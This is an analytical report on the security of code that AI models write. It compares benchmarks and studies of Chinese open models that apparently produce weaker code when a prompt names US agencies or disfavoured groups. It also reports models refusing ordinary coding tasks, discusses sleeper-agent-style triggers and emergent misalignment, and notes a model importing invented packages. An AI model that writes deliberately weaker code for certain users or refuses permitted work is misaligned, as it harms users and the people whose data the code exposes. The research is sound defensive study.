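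The table doesn't show which family improved fastest, because the releases cover different lengths of time. The first OpenAI and Google models date from 2024, while MiniMax's three releases span less than six months. The gap also didn't narrow with every release. GPT-5 had a slightly narrower gap than its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and at 50 attempts, the middle releases of Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot had significantly wider gaps than their first releases. CWEval has been public since January 2025, so its tasks may have been in newer models' training data, which would exaggerate the improvement in every family.

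The marginal harm of an open release depends more on the models' current gaps than on the trend. On single attempts, the newest flagships' gaps ranged from 0.13 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the five open flagships in between. On tasks like these, a freelancer who switched to an open flagship would probably get more code that works but is insecure if they had been using GPT-5.6 Sol, and less if they had been using Gemini 3.1 Pro. Whether an open release raises or lowers the flaw rate therefore depends on which closed model its users would otherwise have chosen.

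The newest open flagship models have between 397 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, far too many for a laptop. The researchers ran them on servers with eight graphics processors each, mostly using compressed versions published by the models' developers. A freelancer would normally use such a model through a hosting company.

### Flagships and their compact versions

Santos de Moura and colleagues compared 11 compact models with their flagships at one attempt and at 50, for a total of 22 comparisons. The difference was significant in nine comparisons, and the compact model had the wider gap in eight of those.

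With one attempt, though, only four of the 11 pairs differed significantly. The compact model was worse in three and better in one. The table shows the most recent pair from each family and marks significant differences with an asterisk. A positive number means the compact model's gap was wider.

| Compact model | Flagship | Difference, one attempt | Difference, 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.3* | +4.0* |
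| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | +5.9* | +4.2 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash (Z.ai) | GLM 4.7 | +1.9 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Qwen 3.5 397B | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −4.8* | −1.5 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash came out six months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its advantage may come from being newer. Where compact models do worse than larger ones, the gap is about six points, compared with 15 points between the two closed flagships.

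On single attempts, DeepSeek V4 Flash writes working code almost as often as DeepSeek's flagship but secure code less often, so the freelancer would see no sign of the problem in everyday use. GLM 4.7 Flash falls short of its own flagship by similar amounts on both measures, so its users will at least notice when code doesn't work.

Qwen 3.5 27B has about a fifteenth as many parameters as the family's flagship, yet Santos de Moura and colleagues found no significant difference in the gap. Size seems to matter less here than it did for invented package names. But the open models with high rates of invented names in the 2026 tests had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and they tested no models that small.

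### Signatures, logs and flaws that came back

CWE-347, a failure to check a digital signature properly, was the only type of weakness that separated the open families from the closed ones. When a customer logs in, a website often issues a signed token that proves who they are on later requests. A program that doesn't check the signature properly may accept a token it should reject. Google's and OpenAI's models all improved on this weakness, and their compact models improved the most. No open family made a comparable gain.

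Across the 32 models, 73% of the working Go programs for this weakness were insecure, as were 71% of the C programs, but only 4% of the Python ones. The insecure C, Go and JavaScript programs checked the signature with the right key but accepted any of a group of signing methods called HMAC, when they should have required a specific one. Python's library requires the programmer to name the method before it reads a token, so almost all the models' Python programs named it.

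Python code is less secure than JavaScript code where Python's library is less strict. For CWE-502, which involves loading untrusted data, 80% of working Python programs were insecure, compared with none of the JavaScript ones. The Python tasks imported an unsafe loader for YAML files, and most models used it, while the JavaScript loader is safe by default.

So library maintainers could also have prevented a loss like the web shop's. A maintainer who makes the safe option the default protects the users of every model, including people who run old open weights that no developer will update. The change may break older programs that rely on the unsafe option, but the maintainer has to make it only once.

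Almost every model failed on two other weaknesses. In log injection (CWE-117), a program copies a visitor's text into its log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can add false entries. HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) comes from the same omission in the headers sent with a web page. GPT-5 avoided the header flaw in more than half of its working programs, but GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain.

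Results for cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which an attacker's text runs as code in another visitor's browser, differed across the open families. The share of insecure code fell to zero for OpenAI's flagship and dropped sharply for DeepSeek's and MiniMax's. It stayed at the maximum for Qwen's models and rose for Moonshot's.

Some newer models made mistakes that older ones had avoided. The newest OpenAI models wrote code that reads outside the permitted memory (CWE-125), which GPT-4o never did in these tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer overflows (CWE-190) among the newest models, though the previous release had produced almost none. GPT-5.6 Luna was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses with the highest average rates.

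The researchers traced one regression to a likely cause, a change in how the models' code searches text. Older models wrote code that looked for exactly the words the user typed. Code from the newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treats those words as a search pattern, which is more flexible but lets an attacker enter a pattern that takes a very long time to match. Regressions like this also complicate the idea that closed models are easier to fix, because a company that replaces its model for every user at once can spread a new flaw as quickly as a fix, while someone with open weights can stay on the old version.

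The results for several weaknesses come from only one or two tasks, so Santos de Moura and colleagues treat them as observations about the benchmark's tasks. The signature result needs the same caution.

### Why Llama seemed to stand still

Cannavale and colleagues used the same 119 tasks and reached a less favourable conclusion about open models. They tested four successive releases each of GPT, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama, with ten answers per task, or 14,280 programs in all. At ten attempts, the newest GPT model had a gap of 10 points, the newest Claude Sonnet 17.7 and the newest Llama 25.2. Only GPT and Claude Sonnet had narrowed their gaps significantly since the first release tested. On path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder, the insecure share of Claude Sonnet's working code fell from 99% to 44%, while Llama's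 stayed near 100%.

They read this as stagnation among open-weight models, but Llama was the only open family in the study, and the final comparison can't separate the effect of openness from those of age and size. The paper dates Llama 4 Scout, the newest Llama model tested, to January 2025, Claude 4.5 Sonnet to September 2025 and GPT-5.2 to December 2025. The three earlier Llama models had 70 billion parameters, while the paper lists Scout at 17 billion. The team chose Scout over a much larger Llama 4 model because their computing power was limited.

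The two studies' results are very similar where they overlap. On single attempts, GPT's gap narrowed from 0.36 to 0.144 in Cannavale and colleagues' tests and from 0.30 to 0.13 in Santos de Moura and colleagues'. Both teams found log injection almost everywhere and found that memory errors had returned in the newest closed models. Llama 4 Scout's gap was 0.296, much wider than GPT-5.2's but close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.28.

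### Veracode's scans

The security company Veracode has published the most widely reported figures. It gives each model 80 tasks, five for each combination of four languages (Python, JavaScript, Java and C#) and four types of flaw. The prompts contain no security advice. Veracode's own scanner then checks the code without running it, according to the company's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026).

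The average pass rate hardly changed in a year. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) put it at 56% in July 2026, compared with 55% in the original report. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 68%, and six of the 11 newly tested models scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) reports little difference by model size, with pass rates of 53% for large models and 51% for both medium and small ones.

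On 29 October 2026, Veracode (2026) announced its first meaningful gain since the series began. The average had risen to 62%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol shared first place at 73%. Veracode gave the previous high as 68%, but in November 2025 Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini and 70% for GPT-5 on its 80-task test. Compared with those scores, the new record is an improvement of one point, which is less than one task out of 80. (GPT-5 Mini is also another compact model that did at least as well as its flagship.)

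Jeroen Vonk, a blogger who builds his site with Claude, checked the October figures. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that Veracode tested 18 models in October and 11 in July, so part of the rise may come from newer models joining the list. The pass rates by type of flaw barely moved:

| Type of flaw | July 2026 (%) | October 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
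| Weak cryptography | 87 | 87.4 |
| SQL injection | 83 | 83.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 15 | 18 |
| Log injection | 12 | 12.6 |

Vonk could not reconcile these figures with the headline. The 18 models' scores average 62.1%, but the four flaw types average 50.4% and the four languages 52.9%. He suggests that Veracode may weight the tasks in a way it has not explained. If the October round kept five tasks in every pairing, all three averages would be equal, so uneven numbers of tasks are unlikely to be the reason. July has the same problem, since the flaw types average about 49% but the headline is 56%. The figures for each flaw type therefore seem a safer guide than the overall average.

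The average stayed flat for so long because models nearly always avoid two of Veracode's four flaws and nearly always introduce the other two. That choice of flaws puts the average somewhere around 50%. The relevant flaw for the bicycle shop is SQL injection, which models avoided about five times out of six.

Veracode sells code scanning, so it benefits when customers distrust code written by models. According to Vonk, the October post concludes that a mid-tier model with Veracode's scanner beats a top model without checks. That may well be true, but it also promotes Veracode's product. The finding on log injection is better supported, because two academic teams got much the same result by running attacks.

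Veracode's explanation for that finding is less convincing. It argues that log injection is hard to avoid because a model has to follow a user's input through the whole application. In CWEval, however, the input arrives in the same short function that writes the log, and models still fail almost every time. Removing line breaks from the input takes one extra step, which models seem to leave out by default.

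### Why the studies disagree

The same model can get very different results depending on the test. In CWEval, OpenAI's flagship ended with no cross-site scripting flaws in its working code. In August 2026, the same model passed only 60% of Veracode's tests for this type of flaw, according to Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn't a Uniformly Safer Model*.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results vary even more. About 66% of its CWEval programs worked and were secure. But SecurityBrief reported on a study by Ilya Kabanov in which the figure for Gemini and three other closed models was between 24% and 36% on 200 tasks from two other benchmarks. (Checkmarx, which also sells code security products, paid for the study but said it did not design the tests.)

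Part of the difference comes from how researchers detect flaws. A scanner looks for known patterns. Peng and colleagues give the example of a rule in CodeQL, a widely used scanner, that flags three common ways of checking a web address badly. The rule misses equally bad checks written slightly differently and flags a safe one. According to Santos de Moura and colleagues, the paper that introduced the benchmark SecurityEval tested code from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and reported the targeted flaw in 18% of samples using CodeQL and 74% by hand. Running an attack on the code avoids these mistakes, but it is practical mainly for small programs and finds only flaws that someone wrote an attack for.

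The choice of tasks matters at least as much. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) scanned code from five open models of 8 to 34 billion parameters, including CodeLlama, and found that 27% to 32% of the programs were insecure. Veracode's figure in October 2026 was 38% for 18 models, including the best closed ones. The gap probably reflects the different tasks used, rather than CodeLlama writing safer code than current models. Other researchers had already removed prompts that required insecure code or gave away the answer from the tasks Datta and colleagues used. That clean-up had raised the share of secure code by 10.4 percentage points on one set of prompts and 17.7 on another.

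The results also differ because the tests cover different languages. In October, models passed only 31% of Veracode's Java tests, compared with 57% to 64% for the other three languages. CWEval has no Java tasks but includes C, where most models did worst.

Tests on small functions may also overstate how secure the models' code is, since real code sits inside a larger project. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A.S.E*, built 120 tasks from real vulnerabilities in 40 web projects on GitHub. They removed the code around each vulnerability, gave the model related files and asked it to write the missing code. A scanner with rules written for that vulnerability then checked whether the new code had the same flaw. The best of 26 commercial and open models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a total score of 52.79. This score combines security with code quality and consistency, so it is not a pass rate like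 Veracode's. The researchers also found that models that do well on short snippets often struggled with whole projects.

These differences make it unsafe to compare a closed model's score in one study with an open model's score in another. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, and they roughly agree on the effect of model size. Veracode's October figures, as Vonk reports them, are 55% for large models and 51% for small ones, a difference about as modest as the penalty for compact models in CWEval. Santos de Moura and colleagues' comparison of open and closed models covers the largest number of open families, but it leaves out Claude and predates GPT-6-Sol. The best closed models may have moved ahead again since then.

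### What prevention would cost

Some of the insecure code would disappear if users asked for secure code. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested six models on CWEval. Even with ten attempts per task, the models produced code that was both working and secure on fewer than half the tasks on average. Adding an instruction to write secure code made more of the working code secure and hardly changed how often the code worked. The freelancer may not think to add this instruction, but a tool maker can include it in every request at almost no cost.

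A tool can also scan the code and send its warnings back to the model. Datta and colleagues did this three times for each program, and the share of secure code rose from 70.7% to 79.4%, with most of the gain in the first round. However, they used the same scanner to produce the warnings and score the results, so some of the improvement may be insecure code that the scanner no longer flags.

Developers can find these flaws cheaply before releasing a model. Santos de Moura and colleagues had a budget of 600 dollars to query eight closed models for 95,200 programs, or about 75 dollars per model at most. For a similar sum, a developer could compare each new model with its predecessor on each weakness. Training the model to avoid the flaws would cost more, and an open-weight developer has to do it before release to reach users who never update.

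## Chinese open models tested with American users

The vulnerability tests described so far did not tell the model who the code was for, so their average flaw rates could hide a higher rate for one group of customers. In May 2026 Booz Allen, an American defence contractor and consulting firm, tested whether Chinese models write worse code for American users. According to its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130% when the prompt said the code was for a US government agency. Booz Allen published too little data to show how large the effect is. Two better-documented studies also found that naming a customer can change how secure the code is, but by much less.

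### Changing only the customer

Booz Allen tested Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each request combined a coding task with a system prompt, the standing instructions a tool maker gives a model. The system prompt began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and ended with one of 27 trigger phrases, while the wording of the task stayed the same. One phrase was blank, as a baseline. Others named a US federal agency, a US bank, China's central government, a Uyghur human rights group or, as neutral controls, a local restaurant and a football fan club.

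Four of the eight tasks asked for new software, such as an admin console or a login system. Three asked for an addition to existing software, and one asked for an audit of a program with ten planted flaws. In some experiments, one of five personas (longer descriptions of the user) replaced the trigger phrase. Because a model's answers vary, the team repeated key tests up to 15 times. It scored the code with a conventional scanner, a search for known bad patterns and a language model acting as reviewer.

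The chart in Booz Allen's technical appendix compares the US federal agency prompt with the baseline:

| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −18% |

Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that the security of Kimi's code did not change, and that its overall score was the lowest of the five models, below Claude's. This is hard to reconcile with what Booz Allen stated, that the Chinese models generally produced less secure code.

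The models also refused some mock US government tasks about subjects that are sensitive in China. MiniMax refused 80% of the time, Qwen 54%, Kimi 32%, DeepSeek 8% and Claude 2%. These refusals inconvenience the user but don't introduce flaws into software.

### How much the figures can bear

Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of the 3,389 runs counted in the appendix for vulnerabilities, and it attributes the difference to refusals. But 70% of the runs went unscored, while the refusal rates given above average about 35%, and those rates are for the most sensitive tasks. Refusals therefore seem unlikely to explain all the missing scores.

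Booz Allen does not give the number of runs behind any bar in its chart. If the 1,016 scored runs were spread evenly over five models and 27 phrases, there would be seven or eight for each combination. If the figures come only from the admin console, the chart's example task, each bar compares at most 15 programs with 15 others. The chart also has no error bars, so the changes for MiniMax, DeepSeek and Claude could all be noise. A 130% rise is less likely to be chance, but nobody outside the firm can calculate the probability.

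In a webinar published with Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code*, the researchers said that their software runs more tests than they had planned when it detects a possible effect. This is a good way to check a result if the team analyses the new runs separately, but combining them with the runs that first looked unusual will tend to exaggerate the effect.

It is also unclear what the score measures. The appendix describes Kimi's "vulnerability density" as flat, which suggests that the score counts flaws relative to the amount of code. In the webinar, the researchers said Claude wrote more code for a US agency and the Chinese models wrote less. If the score is a density, Claude's 18% improvement could come from the same number of flaws in 22% more code. Length alone probably doesn't explain Qwen's result, because its programs would have to shrink by more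 than half.

The wording of the personas could also affect the code. The neutral persona is a senior engineer with a project to build. The American one works for a defence contractor, faces rigorous security review, must meet named government standards and takes pride in "hardened, production-grade code". The two therefore differ in both the user's nationality and the demand for security. Comparing the American persona with the Chinese one would be fairer, because their security wording is similar.

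The headline chart avoids this problem because the phrase "for a United States federal agency" contains no security instructions, but it doesn't include other customers for comparison. Booz Allen tested phrases naming China's central government and a local restaurant but left those results out of its charts. Qwen's code might have become worse for any government, or for any named customer.

*The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical element at a time from security-related prompts and found significant changes in how often open models wrote insecure code.

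In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing the user changes the code that two American models write. They collected more than 35,000 programs from Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, using 18 personas that varied in nationality, gender and experience. With a persona, Gemini's code was correct slightly less often, and GPT-OSS's more often. They found no systematic effect on security, but their tasks were programming puzzles, which offer far fewer chances for a security flaw than a login system does.

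Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result. It does technology work for the US government, sells AI evaluation and uses only American models. Its report recommends banning untrusted models from government and critical infrastructure work, which would presumably increase demand for firms that can certify models as trustworthy. This interest doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the firm did publish Kimi's result and acknowledge that it has no proof of intent. But the interest is a reason to want the run counts and the missing controls.

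The developers of the four Chinese models did not respond when Fox News asked them for comment. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Fox News that the evidence was not enough to support the report's causal claims or to generalise to Chinese models as a whole. He also thought it unlikely that a real government employee would name their employer in a prompt. Booz Allen's researchers replied in the webinar that people at start-ups often mention the final customer. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher who found the study credible, answered the same objection by pointing out that a coding agent reads existing files, and the licence notice at the top of a file often names the company or agency that owns it.

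### DeepSeek and Tibet

The security company CrowdStrike had already run a larger experiment on DeepSeek-R1, and Booz Allen borrowed its prompt format. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes combining each of 50 coding tasks with 121 trigger phrases and running each combination five times, for 30,250 requests per model. CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the answers. A Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the firm had reached the Chinese models online, although its report also mentions locally hosted copies. In CrowdStrike's experiment, a language model scored the code from 1 to 5 for vulnerability. The scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person also scored.

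CrowdStrike found vulnerabilities in 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers when the prompt contained no trigger phrase, and in 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

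The Tibet prompt also mentioned an industrial control system, however, so it changed two things. CrowdStrike gave its first results to the *Washington Post* in September 2025, and the extract in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors* gives a flaw rate of 22.8% for industrial control systems with no group or region mentioned. If the two sets of figures are comparable, Tibet accounts for only 4.4 of the 8.2 extra points. Each phrase had at most 250 answers, so a difference of 4.4 points could easily be chance. The evidence for a political effect is stronger where CrowdStrike pooled many phrases about the same group, but it did not publish those rates.

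The highest rate of insecure code in the *Washington Post* account was 42.1%, for control systems run by the Islamic State, which governments other than China's also oppose. American clients received the most secure code, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. Booz Allen reported the opposite for three later Chinese models.

In one test, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to build a web app for a Uyghur community. The model wrote sign-up pages and an admin panel, but the app never checked who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel and read the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club produced milder flaws. Such an app would expose its members, who had no say in which model wrote it.

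### Attacking Qwen3-Coder's apps

In October 2026 Hirundo, a company that sells modified versions of open models, tested a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder (Luria, 2026, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*). Hirundo repeatedly asked the model to build the same web service, with sign-up, login and storage for a private secret, and changed only the customer in the system prompt. It then ran each app and attacked it with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. An app counted as hackable if at least one attack worked, which is a much easier measure to interpret than Booz Allen's score.

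There were 190 apps for each named customer. For a US defence contractor, 70% were hackable, compared with 59% for a Chinese defence contractor. Hirundo describes this as "19% more likely", which is correct as a relative increase, but the difference is 11 percentage points. If the apps are treated as independent samples, a rough 95% range for that difference is about 1 to 21 points. Booz Allen's 130% can't be the same kind of quantity, because a 130% increase would take a hackable rate of 59% to 136%.

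Hirundo also reported that nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's secrets, compared with about a third for a neutral customer. In its tests where the prompt also asked for secure code, 74% of the apps for the US contractor were hackable, compared with 59% for neutral customers.

Each of these gaps comes from a different comparison. One compares the US contractor with a Chinese contractor, another compares it with neutral customers, and the Hong Kong result concerns leaks, not hackable apps. With several customers and two outcomes to choose from, some gaps will look significant by chance. Hirundo also chose the task because, of 11 tasks in a small trial, it had shown the clearest gap. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes this choice and reports finding no independent replication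 and no reply from the Qwen team by 1 November.

Hirundo then trained the model further to remove what it calls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. None of the three gaps was statistically significant in the modified model, and Hirundo takes this as proof that the political alignment caused them. But one gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer remained, according to the study's appendix. Further training of any kind might also change an 11-point difference. Training a copy of the model for just as long on something unrelated to politics would have been a useful control.

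### Sabotage or side effect

Hirundo compares Qwen3-Coder to a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Heim told Fox News that Anthropic researchers have shown such training is possible, but he found it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had done it with these triggers. He suspected the behavior was a side effect of training the models to follow the party line. CrowdStrike also thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. Hirundo acknowledges in an appendix that its study cannot show whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

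CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model to behave one way in a narrow area changes its behaviour elsewhere. If training taught DeepSeek-R1 to associate Falun Gong with bad things, the name might lead it to write bad code. Another possibility is that the code mentioning Tibet in its training data came from less experienced programmers than the code mentioning the United States.

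*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared models from seven developers before and after post-training, the stage in which a developer shapes how the model answers. The models had to choose between countries in paired scenarios. After post-training, six of the seven leaned further towards their developer's country or region. The shift was largest for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from neutral on China to favouring it at odds of about 18 to 1. But the test measured opinions, and a biased opinion need not lead to insecure code.

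Some of the models' reasoning suggests how naming a US agency as the customer might worsen their code. Booz Allen's researchers said that some models given such a customer spent 70 to 150 lines reasoning about what Chinese policy allowed before writing ordinary software. The researchers think this made the code worse. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military work, but wrote missile-telemetry code anyway and imported six packages that did not exist. Kimi's reasoning also cited Chinese law, but its code got no worse. Qwen3-Coder, which had the largest change, exposed little of its reasoning.

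The evidence fits a side effect better than sabotage. The effect is large in one Chinese model but absent in another under the same laws, and in DeepSeek-R1 it was strongest for a group that nearly every government opposes. It also added only 11 hackable apps per hundred, when most of the apps were already hackable, and a saboteur would presumably want something more reliable. Outsiders still can't rule out sabotage, because the insecure code would look the same either way.

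### When the loss falls on one group

A modest gap can matter a good deal if it affects the right customers. The loss formula from earlier can be applied to each group *g* separately and added up:

$$L = \sum_g N_g \times f_g \times s_g \times e_g \times H_g$$

Suppose people build 95,000 ordinary apps and 5,000 apps for defence contractors and dissident groups, all with a flaw rate of 20%. As in the web shop example, each flaw in an ordinary app carries an expected loss of 500 dollars. Each flaw in the other apps carries an expected loss of 5,000 dollars, because more capable attackers want those customers' data and a leak does more damage. The total expected loss is 14.5 million dollars. If the flaw rate rises to 26% for the defence contractors and dissident groups alone, the average flaw rate rises only from 20% to 20.3%, but the total expected loss rises to 16 million dollars. A benchmark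 whose prompts don't mention the customer would miss this increase.

If the gap is a side effect, the developer has no reason to keep it and is probably the party that can prevent it most cheaply, by running its usual security tests with different customers named. A tool maker can leave the customer's name out of the system prompt, but an agent may still find it in the files. Because the weights are open, outsiders can also look for the problem and try to fix it, as Hirundo did.

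None of this works well against sabotage, because the developer would not fix the gap and could choose a trigger that nobody would think to test. It would be safer to keep the model away from sensitive work or have someone else check all its code. Booz Allen's proposed ban on Chinese models in government work makes most sense if the gap is sabotage. If it is a side effect, the ban would exclude Kimi K2.5, which had the best score in Booz Allen's own test, and could miss affected models from elsewhere. CrowdStrike also tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and found that its biases were often more extreme than R1's. Any American company could train a model on the same answers and release it under its own name.

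## Fine-tuned and compressed copies of open models

People have published hundreds of thousands of altered copies of released models under new names, usually with less documentation than the originals. Whether a copy writes less secure code than the original depends on how its maker altered it. In recent experiments, training on secure code reduced flaws, training on unrelated text may have added some, and heavy compression made very small models invent many more package names. Most of these experiments used tasks with few chances for security flaws, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

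### Copies of copies

Most open-weight developers publish their models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models there and linked each derivative to the parent its uploader had named. They found 191,072 pairs in which one model was a fine-tune of another. In 40,922 of these, about one in five, the parent was itself a fine-tune. Some chains of derivatives ran to nearly 40 generations. The true numbers are higher, because uploaders don't have to name a parent.

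IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives. People had made 18 of them directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantisation. The other 128 descended from two of the five fine-tunes. If either of those two had a tendency to write bad code, many of the models derived from it could have inherited that tendency, even if IBM's original never had it.

Laufer and colleagues estimated how much derivatives differ from their originals by comparing the models' metadata, such as their languages, licences and task labels. Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did, and the resemblance weakened over generations. Two fine-tunes of the same parent were more alike than either was to the parent, which suggests that people tend to change models in similar ways. But the comparison covered only metadata, and two models with identical metadata can write very different code.

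A model card is the page where a developer describes how a model was built and tested. A derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording such as "automatically generated". A short card gives the freelancer less information, though someone may still have tested the model. The licence also changes in about 15% of cases, often to looser terms.

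### Training that helps and training that may hurt

A cheap way to fine-tune a model is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each weight matrix it covers:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Suppose *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Then *B* is 4,096 by *r* and *A* is *r* by 4,096, where *r* is a small number the tuner chooses. If *r* is 32, *B* and *A* together hold 262,144 numbers, about 1.6% of the 16.8 million in *W*. The tuner can publish the correction alone, as an "adapter", or add it to the weights and publish a complete model.

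Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026), in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with LoRA to write safer code. DeepSeek had already derived that model from one of Alibaba's Qwen models by distillation, which here means training it on the answers of DeepSeek's own R1. The researchers also tested closed models from OpenAI and Google. Each model completed programs in four programming languages, across ten scenarios that each focused on one weakness. The researchers then compared fine-tuning with three ways of rewording the prompt, using the scanner CodeQL to look for flaws.

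Fine-tuning reduced flaws the most, by about 80% on average according to the researchers, although it is unclear whether they are comparing it with the unaltered models or with the second-best method. All four methods removed SQL injection, the flaw in the web shop. But the researchers fine-tuned the models on secure answers to the same ten scenarios they used for testing, so the models may have learned little beyond those answers. Some of the fixes also introduced new flaws, often in the code meant to check a user's input.

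A comparison of already released models gives better evidence that training on code can improve security. *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?* (2025) found that models tuned on code generally wrote more secure code than the general-purpose models they came from.

Someone might also tune a coding model for a purpose unrelated to code, such as a friendlier tone. To test how this affects the code, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on 2,000 public comments that contained no code, using harmless comments for some copies and toxic ones for others. They then gave each copy the Python problems in HumanEval and checked the answers with Bandit, which looks for security flaws, and Pylint, which looks for coding mistakes in general.

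Wu and colleagues reported that flaws rose by 16% after fine-tuning with harmless comments and by 34% with toxic ones. These figures are based on the sum of the two checkers' rates, and Pylint produced most of the flags. The table lists each checker's rate separately for the Qwen runs that differ only in the type of comment. A "pass" means going through the training data once.

| Training | Bandit (%) | Pylint (%) | Problems solved at first attempt (%) |
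|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.86 | 6.18 | 15.85 |
| Harmless, 1 pass | 5.11 | 6.12 | 15.85 |
| Toxic, 1 pass | 4.66 | 7.74 | 15.85 |
| Harmless, 1 pass, larger steps | 4.65 | 13.17 | 17.68 |
| Toxic, 1 pass, larger steps | 6.14 | 13.19 | 18.29 |
| Harmless, 2 passes | 3.93 | 7.91 | 16.71 |
| Toxic, 2 passes | 4.26 | 9.14 | 16.83 |
| Harmless, 8 passes | 3.43 | 6.59 | 18.90 |
| Toxic, 8 passes | 3.80 | 8.64 | 18.54 |

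Wu and colleagues concluded that longer training makes the problem worse. Bandit's figures for these runs suggest the opposite, and after eight passes both copies had slightly lower rates than the untuned model. Llama's Bandit rate was 1.19% before fine-tuning and ranged from 0.95% to 2.74% afterward.

The last column gives another reason for doubt, because the untuned Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, solved only 16% of the problems. Afrin, Xu and Mastropaolo (2025), in *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?*, measured 56% on nearly the same problems for a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters. Something probably went wrong with Wu and colleagues' prompts or with the way they extracted code from the answers, and a checker can flag fragments of programs for reasons unrelated to security. So the study is weak evidence that unrelated training makes code less secure. It does show that a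 checker's security score can change while the share of problems solved stays exactly the same.

A tuner might also train a model on insecure code, either on purpose or by collecting programs without checking them. The 2025 experiments on emergent misalignment, the effect that CrowdStrike suspected in DeepSeek-R1, did this deliberately, and the models learned to write insecure code. Models seem to pick up the habit less readily from real-world code. *Poison with Style* (2026) reports that models tuned on vulnerable programs from public repositories still wrote vulnerable code at a rate it considers low. It attributes this mainly to the models' earlier safety training, but also to the variety of real programs. A few insecure files in a large training set are therefore probably less harmful than a dataset made up entirely of one kind of flaw.

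### Four bits per parameter

Developers commonly release models with 16 bits for each parameter. At that precision, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes of memory, more than many laptops can spare. Quantisation to four bits cuts this to about 3.5 gigabytes plus some overhead. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software rounds every parameter to the nearest one, usually after rescaling the parameters in small groups. The rounding slightly changes the probability of each next word. This matters more for package names than for ordinary sentences, which often still make sense with a different word, because a changed package name refers to a different package or to none at all.

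In *Secure or Suspect?*, Haque, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen models of five sizes for commands to install packages for the Go programming language, before and after compressing the models. The table shows the share of package names that were invented, for tasks based on Stack Overflow questions. The first figure for the largest model is calculated from the published change.

| Parameters (billions) | Full precision (%) | 4-bit (%) |
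|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.6 | 96.1 |
| 1.5 | 46.2 | 62.9 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 92.1 |
| 7 | 34.0 | 10.2 |
| 14 | about 30.5 | 37.1 |

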